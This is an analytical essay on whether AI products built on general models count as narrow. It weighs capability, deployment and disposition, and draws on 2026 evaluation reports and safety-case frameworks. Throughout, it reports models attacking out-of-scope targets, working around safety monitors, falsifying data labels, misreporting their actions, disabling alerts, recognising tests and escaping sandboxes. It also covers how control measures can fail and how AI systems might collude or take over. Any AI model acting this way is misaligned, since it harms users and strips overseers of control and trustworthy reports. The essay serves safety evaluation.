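They would also have to decide how to treat requests for permission. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked before attacking, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused. The same disposition could therefore be fairly safe when someone supervises the service but dangerous when no one does.

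OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks planted infrastructure during very hard problems (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a safety monitor's refusal (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access error (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Completes an out-of-scope attack in simulation (AISI, via Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

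The first three rows show results at the models' highest reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% rather than 55.4% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so the score evidently depends on the settings.

Part of the reversal may come from counting attempts in one test and completions in the other. The tests also offer different temptations, and a model might have learned to leave a suspicious nearby server alone but not an open-source project. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on environments designed to match its test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's result on that test is therefore some evidence that restraint generalises, while AISI's result is evidence that it doesn't generalise far enough. OpenAI warns that a zero on its test does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary.

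### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a vendor gives Translator C 300 opportunities to take an out-of-scope action and it takes none. The arithmetic for failed capability tests applies here too. If the opportunities are independent and the true rate of taking such actions is 1%, the chance of 300 clean results is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the vendor can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most about 1%.

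A rate above 1% would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. This uncertainty is more worrying than in a capability test, because a deployed service may get more opportunities for a violation in an hour than it had in the whole test. At 1,000 opportunities a day, a rate of 1% means about 10 violations a day.

| Opportunities in the test, with no violation | Highest rate consistent with this (95% confidence) | Violations at 1,000 opportunities a day |
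|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, a rate that almost any test would detect.

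Refusals shrink the sample further. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case. Two of the models often refused to engage with the research. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so such a run shouldn't count towards the 300.

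The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A vendor who runs one scenario 300 times learns mostly about that scenario. The bound applies to situations like those in the test, and OpenAI's test with planted answers, for example, covered just two pieces of infrastructure. For the bound to cover next year's customers, the vendor would need to test the system on opportunities like those the customers will create.

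Replaying real work can give a more representative sample. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding product and had Astra produce a new final turn for each, while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Many of the tasks may have offered no reason to overstep, so these rates don't measure how often a model oversteps when it has a reason to, but they are useful to someone who plans to deploy the model on similar work.

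### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching. Its clean runs would then show how it behaves under observation, when the vendor needs to know how it behaves in use.

Models now commonly recognise that they are being evaluated. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

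In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the vendor's 300 runs as tests, only the other 150 provide any information about its behaviour in use, so the highest violation rate consistent with the record doubles to 2%, or 20 violations a day. If it recognised all 300, the record sets no upper limit on that rate.

The vendor can't be sure which runs to discard, because the figures include only the runs where the model wrote in its reasoning that it recognised a test. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's about misbehaviour, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. Astra may therefore recognise some tests without writing that it has. The remaining runs may also be the ones with the mildest temptations, since an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat is itself a sign of a test.

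OpenAI's replayed tasks were harder to identify as tests, but Astra still expressed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that recognizing tests does not explain the whole difference between the two models, but weaker evidence about Astra's absolute rate.

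Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack a target because it has correctly concluded that the target is fake. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it was right that the target was fake, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence of how it behaves on the real internet.

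A model can be wrong about whether a target is real, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. AISI cites earlier incidents in which models took out-of-scope actions after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that holds back only from targets it believes are real is therefore bounded only to the extent that it can tell real targets from simulated ones.

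## Whether a general model in a narrow harness counts as narrow

Translator B runs on a general model inside a harness built only for translation. Whether that makes it narrow depends on the criterion, and a fourth example, which can spend money, helps show why.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service chat agent on the same general model as Translators B and C. The agent can look up the logged-in customer's orders and issue refunds, and its system prompt tells it to refund only goods that arrived damaged. The payment software rejects any refund above $200, any second refund on the same order, and any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

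| | Capability | Deployment | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator A | Passes, unless someone retrains it heavily | Passes for actions, fails for text | Passes, with nothing else to pursue |
| Translator B | Fails | Passes for actions, fails for text | Unknown without tests |
| Translator C | Fails | Fails | Unknown without tests, and everything depends on it |
| Refund agent | Fails | Passes for large payments, fails for small ones and for text | Unknown without tests |

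### The verdicts

Only Translator A passes the capability test, and even that result depends on the success rate and elicitation budget used. If an engineer retrained its network on complaints paired with polite replies, it would probably learn something, but teaching it to write working malware would take so much training that starting from a translation network would help little.

The other three products use the same weights, so the criterion gives the same result for all three. A general model can by definition perform many unrelated tasks, and a system prompt or a missing tool doesn't change that. A general model can still pass, however, because the criterion is about particular off-task activities. A small general model may be unable to write a working exploit within any customer's budget. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were also general, apart from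 the biology they had never learned. A vendor can therefore be right that its general model can't do some specific dangerous thing, but it would be wrong to claim that the model can only translate.

Translators A and B are equally bounded by their deployment, because this bound doesn't depend on the weights. A hostile programmer typing in place of either network could send the customer any English text, including a fake invoice, but couldn't send an email or change a file. Translator A is the safer product because of what its network can't do, not because of its harness.

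Translator C fails because the same programmer could email the client's files to a stranger. Its limits on calls and spending restrict how long that could go on, but one email is enough to leak the files.

The refund agent is a mixed case. Its payment limits hold whatever the model outputs, but they apply to each order separately. If the shop has 10,000 refundable orders, the agent could pay out $2 million without exceeding any limit. A daily cap in the payment software would limit the total. Even then, the agent could refund $150 for a lamp that arrived intact, which its task does not authorise. It could also promise a customer $5,000 that the software would never pay, and the shop's staff would have to resolve the problem.

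Translator A meets the disposition criterion almost automatically. Its training gave it no other role to take on and it has no opportunities to overstep, so there is no rate of overstepping to measure. The general model's disposition has to be shown with evidence. For Translator B, the vendor could plant hidden instructions in a few hundred test leases and count how often the translation follows them. Those results wouldn't carry over to Translator C, which runs the same model in a different harness with different opportunities to overstep. The shop would have to test its agent with customers who plead, lie or claim to be the manager.

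How good the evidence has to be depends on the hard limits. Suppose the refund agent and Translator C each get 1,000 opportunities a day to overstep and do so in 1% of them. Ten wrongful refunds would cost the shop at most $2,000 a day, which a large shop might accept, but mailing ten client files to strangers every day would put Translator C's vendor out of business.

A general model in a narrow harness can therefore be a narrow product if hard limits confine its effects, though the model itself remains general. Without such limits, the product counts as narrow only if tests of that model in that harness support the claim.

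### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

Barnett's 2023 post about training costs also credited Drexler with correctly predicting, among other things, that there would be millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity. A commenter on LessWrong disagreed and thought GPT-4 was already more unified than readers of Drexler's report would have expected.

Barnett accepted that GPT-4 was more general than earlier systems but asked why anyone should call it more unified. He had used "one huge system" to mean a monolithic agent that takes over from humanity. He expected that if a later GPT did take over, it would do so as millions of copies acting as a coalition.

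The commenter replied that the similarity of the copies mattered, not their number, because everybody had always assumed a dangerous AI would copy itself. The copies of ChatGPT were identical, had mostly the same values and memories, and received every upgrade together. They arguably had less internal conflict than a single human. The commenter added that Drexler had described a modular economy of services, but instead there were three big labs with three big models.

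Barnett granted that the identical copies were a significant point against Drexler's model, but argued that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. He wrote that it was "just a bounded service" and that this was exactly what Drexler had been talking about. The commenter answered that companies sold language models as a service rather than an agent for reasons that had "more to do with business strategy than their underlying nature", and that the trend was towards agents. The commenter suggested making bets and reassessing in two years.

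Barnett and the commenter then argued about whether Barnett had changed his position. Barnett pointed out that the model's values could vary with the prompt, and that nobody had yet observed groups of GPT-4s coordinating, so it was speculative to say they would have no factions. The commenter agreed that there had been little agent-like activity to observe so far, but doubted that different prompts would be enough to set the copies against each other.

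Much of this disagreement comes from using different criteria. Barnett judged GPT-4 by what it did in the products of the time, while the commenter judged it by what the same weights could become in another harness. People were already trying to build such harnesses, including programs like Auto-GPT that call a model repeatedly to pursue a goal. GPT-4 in a plain chat window was about as bounded in its deployment as Translator B, but it was not bounded in its capabilities, since Barnett himself called it a highly general service.

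Barnett's evidence also doesn't show why GPT-4 wasn't plotting. It may have lacked the skill, the means or any tendency to plot, and an observer of the chat product couldn't have told which. The commenter's phrase has a weakness too, because a bound that comes from business strategy is a real bound for as long as the strategy lasts.

They still disagreed about how long it would last, among other things, and the commenter has turned out to be right about that. Companies now sell agents with tools like Translator C's. Barnett's remark about coordination is also out of date. Another participant had warned that isolating instances wouldn't work if they could browse the web and read what other instances had stored there. In AISI's July 2026 tests, later agents did use what an earlier one had left online, but they were all working on the same assigned challenge, so this is poor evidence of a shared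 long-term goal.

The other disagreement is still open. If the weights fix a model's goals regardless of the prompt, products with quite different harnesses could fail in the same way. Barnett acknowledged in the post that problems in a base model might carry over to the models built on it. Another participant added that redundancy only protects against failures that are sufficiently uncorrelated. For instance, if Translator B's vendor has a second copy of the same model check each lease, that copy may miss the same mistakes the first one made.

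Drexler's reassessment that year partly supports each side. He observed that GPT-4 supported unproblematic, task-focused applications, but he also took language models as a sign that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought.

### Classifying by potential

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the case for classifying an AI system by what it could do. The Google DeepMind paper proposes a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and draws six principles from an analysis of existing definitions. The fourth is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind* explains that a system qualifies once someone demonstrates that it can perform the required tasks at the required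 level, even if nobody has deployed it.

*Levels of AGI* argues that requiring deployment would introduce non-technical hurdles, such as legal and social considerations and ethical and safety concerns. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but only one has permission to release its model. If a model had to be deployed to count as AGI, only that developer's model could qualify, and a change in the law could make the other qualify without any change to the model.

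Some definitions of AGI depend on how a system is deployed. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, notes that some people define AGI by economic effects, such as generating $100 billion in profit. A model that its developer never used or released could not meet that definition, however capable it was.

The same reasoning applies to bounded services. A label based on potential stays true when a vendor adds a mail account or a thief copies the weights, and people get the warning before anybody has given the model tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, takes the same approach with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

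But the principle shows only that a model can be general without being deployed, not that a product built on a general model must be general too. Someone can consistently hold that an unreleased model is general and that a translation service running on it is narrow. The framework allows this because it has separate levels for performance, generality and autonomy. In *Position*, a later conference version, Morris and colleagues also discuss how their levels interact with deployment considerations such as autonomy and risk.

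### Classifying the whole product

The people a service affects encounter its model only as deployed, so a classification based solely on the model's potential is not much help to them. If the developer of an app that labels pictures "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" replaced its small network with a general model, that classification would make the app a general system. Its users would still see the same two labels, and the app could do no more to them than before.

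Barnett wrote that human labour is modular even though human assistants can be highly general. Bookkeeping, for example, is a narrow job, though most bookkeepers can also cook and drive. Another participant in the discussion liked the idea of models with broad knowledge and narrow responsibilities, and thought this would probably make them safer, at least in the medium term.

A bookkeeper's job description doesn't prevent forgery. Employers rely on the bookkeeper's character, on audits, and on the bank's refusal to pay large sums without a second signature. The system prompt is the part of a harness most like a job description, so a product isn't narrow just because its prompt describes a narrow job. There must also be either a control in the product that can block the model's actions, as the bank can refuse a payment, or good evidence about the model's character.

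### Can anything be narrow if someone encloses it?

An obvious objection to classifying a system by its harness alone is that a developer could put even the most dangerous model inside the hot dog app and call the result narrow.

Putting a general model in a narrow app would make the app narrow but leave the model as general as before. Computing has long worked this way, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A pocket calculator may contain a chip that could run any program, but nobody thinks the calculator is a general-purpose computer, because pressing its keys can't load a different program. Someone could take the chip out and use it for something else. That is a good reason to keep track of a dangerous chip, but it doesn't change what the calculator does.

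A lease can carry hidden instructions into Translator B, and the translation it produces can mislead people, so it is not enclosed in the way the calculator is. Calling it narrow on the grounds that it is enclosed would be a mistake. Very few products can be enclosed as tightly as the hot dog app and still be worth buying.

The objection is more serious when the harness has an unnoticed flaw, such as an obscure bug in a sandbox. Under the deployment criterion, this harness failed from the start, because some sequence of outputs could always have got through it. If a weak model stays inside for years because it lacks the skill to find the bug, its vendor may credit the harness for a limit that came from the model's capabilities. If the vendor then relies on that record to upgrade the model, the new model could find the bug and get out.

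### What "the system" refers to

A second objection is that the question has no answer, because "the system" could mean the weights, one running instance or the whole product. The weights are a file. A running instance uses that file for one job, with a particular prompt and history. The product is the harness together with every instance it runs.

An instance of the refund agent handles one customer's chat. If that customer has one order, the instance can pay out $200 at most. The product runs thousands of chats and could pay out $2 million, so we might reasonably call each instance bounded and still want a daily cap on the product. Each chat is also limited in time, while the product may keep starting new ones for years.

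The 2023 argument arose partly from the same ambiguity. Barnett counted running copies and got millions of AIs. The commenter called that count trivial and insisted that "in the sense that matters, we have only a handful", which is roughly the number of sets of weights. Both counts were correct. The same confusion can affect a classification by potential. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's scale put ChatGPT at level 1, "emerging", which METR describes as broad capabilities that remain below the median skilled human in most domains. ChatGPT is a product, but those broad capabilities belong to the models inside it.

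The question is still meaningful, because each criterion applies to something different. Capability is a property of the weights, deployment of the product, and disposition of the weights in a context, meaning instances of a certain kind. A vendor who says "our system is narrow" should be able to say whether the weights, the product or the instances are narrow, and the answer usually shows what evidence to ask for.

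### What has to change before the label is false

Two products can both deserve the label "narrow" today and differ greatly in how easily they could lose it. We can test this by asking what would have to change before the label became false, and who could change it. The vendors of the four products might make these claims:

| Claim | What would make it false | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Translator A can only translate | Retraining or replacing the network | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights |
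| Translator B can only return text | Adding a tool | The vendor's engineers |
| Translator B only translates | A new prompt, or an instruction hidden in a lease | The vendor, or anyone who writes a lease |
| Translator C only translates | A new prompt, or an instruction on a web page | The vendor, or anyone who can publish a page it reads |
| The refund agent never pays more than $200 on an order | A changed limit in the payment software | Staff with access to that software |
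| The refund agent refunds only damaged goods | A new prompt, or a persuasive customer | The shop's staff, or any customer |

Prompts constrain a system less firmly than retraining or permissions do, but neither of those is always firmer than the other. If Translator A's vendor connects its network to a mail account, the network still can't write malware, so it keeps its label. The same change to Translator B would mean that it no longer returns only text. But suppose the developer of the general model replaces it with a new version. The $200 limit still holds, because it never depended on the weights. The shop tested the old model, though, so its results no longer support the claim about damaged goods. This can happen even if the shop changes nothing itself, because, as the commenter said of ChatGPT, every copy gets the upgrade.

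Retraining a model isn't always harder than changing its harness. O'Brien and colleagues could easily restore some of the knowledge they had filtered out, whereas a careful business might require two managers to approve any change to a payment limit. The difficulty depends on how well someone guards against the change, whatever kind of change it is.

It also matters whether anyone would notice that a product does more than translate. Retraining produces a new file, and a new permission appears in the settings, so an inspector can find either one by comparing this month's product with last month's. If Translator B follows an instruction hidden in a lease, the inspector will find the same weights, permissions and system prompt as before, even though the claim that it only translates was false for that customer.

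## Which criterion a safety argument about services needs

A customer who hears that a system "only translates" still doesn't know which harms the vendor has ruled out, or on what grounds. Engineers in other fields set out such grounds in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. Six industries in the UK already present safety evidence in this form.

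The framework covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to argue that the chance of one during a stated period is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the software around the models and the people who review flagged outputs. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with specific ones, such as that the weights won't leave the server, and argues for each. An evaluator, perhaps a regulator, judges the argument. Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to read a "risk case" for the other side, as in a trial, and want auditors to be able to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the developer's argument.

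If Translator C mailed a client's files to a stranger, that would not be a catastrophe in this sense. But the same form of argument works for smaller harms, with a less demanding threshold.

AI companies are still some way from producing full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that every frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

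### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Clymer and colleagues sort developers' possible safety arguments by what keeps the system from causing the harm, and their categories match the three criteria fairly well.

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. This is the capability criterion applied to one outcome. Testers list the ways someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted copy of the system. They then design proxy tasks easy enough that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans, and fine-tune the system on those tasks. If it still fails, that is strong evidence of inability, under the conditions already given for failed tests. The developer must also argue that its testers are about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider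 this difficult, because someone may later build a better harness than any the testers tried.

A control argument relies on measures outside the model to keep a capable system from causing the harm, so it corresponds to the deployment criterion.

A trustworthiness argument is that although the system could cause the harm, it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. This argument uses the disposition criterion, so it has the same limits as disposition tests. Customers may collectively put far more effort into jailbreaks than the testers did, and a rare input that triggers terrible behaviour may never come up in 300 test runs.

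Clymer and colleagues add a fourth category, deference, for a future in which people rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. A deference argument is only as strong as the case for trusting the adviser, so the question about dispositions then applies to the adviser.

A safety argument can be narrower than the criterion behind it. Translator B's general model can do far more than translate, but an inability argument might still succeed for a specific harm, such as designing a new pathogen. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on which harm the vendor wants to rule out.

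### Five threats

| Threat | Capability bound | Deployment bound | Disposition bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a customer | Sufficient where the model can't help | Carries the argument otherwise | Gives way to a persistent customer |
| Theft of the weights | Carries the argument | Stays behind with the harness | The thief can train it away |
| Accident within the task | No help, since the task needs the ability | Carries the argument by limiting the loss | No help, since the system means to do the task |
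| Pursuit of the system's own ends | Rarely available for a strong general model | Holds until the system finds a gap | Carries the argument for agents with broad access |
| Coordination among services | Tests of one service don't cover the group | Carries the argument if it covers the links between services | Hard to establish by testing services singly |

In misuse, the customer supplies the bad intention, so a perfectly obedient system is no protection. A system can be disposed to refuse, but the customer chooses the inputs and can keep trying until one works. Refusal rates also vary between releases. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, a general model released in September 2026, as an agent without its extra production safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared.

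If the model has the dangerous ability, the argument therefore has to rest on filters and on who gets access. Vendors can also act against individual accounts, and CBS News reported one such case in September 2026 (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). These bounds lapse in the ways already described, sometimes on a large scale. Constantin (2026) described an 11-month gap in filtering (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

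A thief who has copied the weights has no filter to get past and can fine-tune away any tendency to refuse. The harm is then limited only by what the thief can make the model do within their budget. A developer can instead argue that theft won't happen, but Clymer and colleagues treat this as an assumption the developer must justify before arguing about the system's behaviour. Anthropic evidently thinks its own security needs work. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company delayed pre-training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

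A vendor who only rents access to a model can do almost nothing about theft of the model. The shop's $200 limit on refunds works, but it does not restrict what a thief does with the model behind the refund agent.

In an accident within the task, the system stays in scope but does the job badly. When Translator B gets the notice period in a lease wrong, it is using only its on-task abilities and pursuing only a translation. Removing abilities could make such errors more common. The vendor needs evidence that the system is good at its job, which none of the three criteria requires. A deployment limit can keep the damage from an error small, as the refund limit does whether the agent has misread a photograph of a lamp or acted on a lie.

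It can be hard to tell an accident from disobedience. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of an OpenAI post, describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notices too, and disabled security alerts. If the agent had lacked permission to disable alerts, nobody would have needed to work out whether it had misunderstood the instruction.

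Disposition matters most when the threat is that the system will pursue its own ends. Translator B could do so only through what it writes to the customer, so an argument from its deployment can address much of this threat. Customers buy Translator C, or an agent that works on a company's own software, for its broad access, so a safety argument for either has to rely more on disposition.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the bounds against this threat. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment in all contexts is "very unlikely". It thinks its safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had known misalignment, or hidden misalignment in only some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the hidden misalignment were present in all contexts. The argument therefore depends heavily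 on disposition, and the safeguards are weakest where the disposition claim would be most badly wrong.

Testing services one at a time can miss harmful coordination, because each service might do something harmless that contributes to a harmful result. OpenAI has begun to test for this, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists an evaluation of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. That is useful evidence about disposition, but it covers only the requests the testers thought of, whereas a limit on what services can pass to each other would apply to all requests.

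### Three release decisions in 2026

AI companies made decisions in 2026 that depended on each of the three criteria.

Anthropic relied on capability when it judged whether Opus 5.5 could help someone create novel biological or chemical weapons. It labels capabilities relating to known weapons CB-1 and those relating to novel weapons CB-2, and it treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how well the model could replace scarce human experts. For known weapons, Anthropic does not claim that the model is unable to help, and relies on the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5.1.

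The margin seems to be shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. In November it released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was.

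The teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic linked to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. This weakens an inability argument, because someone with a better harness wouldn't have had those problems. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

OpenAI could not argue that GPT-6 Astra was safe because it was unable to hack. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore relied on a deployment argument and restricted access to these functions.

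OpenAI tightened the restrictions for the next version it released, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to offer a configuration with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group, for specific purposes and with monitoring. The public version still has to refuse dangerous requests reliably. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak in some respects and had to adjust which high-risk requests the model refuses.

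OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so restricting customers is not enough at that level. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense because a model in training or internal testing already has a harness, and OpenAI's July incident happened in one.

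A disposition argument failed in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

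Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete. A model that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to push through ones its user put there on purpose. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the balance is hard to find.

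OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 to do complex work in ChatGPT and its coding product with less human help. It could perhaps have released the model with much tighter permissions, but they would have removed most of the benefit.

OpenAI did not require perfect behaviour before releasing a model. It had released GPT-6 Astra, which in AISI's simulations sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model's reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

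OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card that thezvi quotes, the new model scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so the improvement looks partial. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which suggests it did not want the release to rest on the model's disposition alone.

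### Why the bounds can't simply be multiplied

Developers often combine bounds like this, but multiplying the failure rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose a service attempts an out-of-scope action in 1% of cases, and its harness stopped 99% of the attempts that testers made. If the two failures are independent, an attempt succeeds in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000.

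The calculation assumes that the service's own attempts are as easy to stop as the testers' were. What the vendor needs is

chance of a violation = chance of an attempt × chance that *this system's* attempts succeed.

A capable system may look for a gap in the harness before it acts. Suppose it attempts a violation only when it has found a gap, and half of those attempts succeed. The violation rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times the earlier figure. At 1,000 cases a day, that means five violations a day instead of one every ten days. Both of the vendor's original measurements are still correct, because the service makes attempts in 1% of cases and the harness would stop 99% of the testers' attempts.

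Even a few well-aimed attempts make a large difference. In the table below, attempts aimed at a known gap succeed half the time and all others succeed 1% of the time.

| Share of attempts aimed at a known gap | Chance of a violation in each case |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 50% | About 1 in 390 |
| All | 1 in 200 |

Dependence can also work in the vendor's favour. A system that oversteps mainly when it is confused may make clumsy attempts that the harness stops almost every time. But a vendor who doesn't know when the attempts happen can't assume this. If the system makes an attempt in 1% of cases and the harness has a gap in 1% of cases, the two could always coincide or never coincide. Without further evidence, the vendor can claim only that violations happen in at most 1% of cases.

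The remedy is to test the bounds together. Anthropic did something like this by running its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

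| Model | Used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates are closer to what the vendor needs than the rate of attempts in a sealed sandbox would be, because the gaps were real. But they don't measure how often a properly built sandbox has a gap that the model could find.

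ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement under which an outside assessor, Apollo Research, will soon examine a similar combination at OpenAI. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. That is a better question than how many ordinary violations the safeguards catch.

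### What growing capability does to the other bounds

More capable models are better at finding gaps in their containment. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got past its network isolation through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. A weaker model might never have found the gap. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that OpenAI afterward stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to the same article, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident in July that it can't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

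Capability also makes evidence about disposition harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 had the lowest escape rate in Anthropic's test and that, apart from its twin Fable 5.2, no other recent Claude model suspected as often that it was being evaluated. Its low escape rate could reflect greater restraint, a greater ability to recognise tests, or both. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

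In a recent study, however, OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests still indicated which model was safer. This is reassuring about those warnings, but it may not hold for a model that has a reason to hide its goals.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as AI systems become more powerful. The decisions of 2026 fit this sequence quite well. The sequence is awkward for services because each claim is harder to check than the one it replaces. According to Head Topics, OpenAI itself has warned that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

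Underestimating a model's capability can also make several safety claims fail together. Suppose a vendor gives each of its three claims, about capability, deployment and disposition, a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is far more capable than the tests showed. Such a model could do what the vendor thought impossible, find gaps in the deployment that the vendor missed, and recognise the tests of its disposition. The chance that all three claims are wrong is then at least 1 in 100, however carefully the vendor checked each one separately.

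### Many services on one model

In section 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile when the systems are numerous and diverse. Cooperation is unreliable among systems with different training, knowledge and roles, and one system may be enough to expose a plan. A developer could therefore use some systems to check others without fully trusting any of them.

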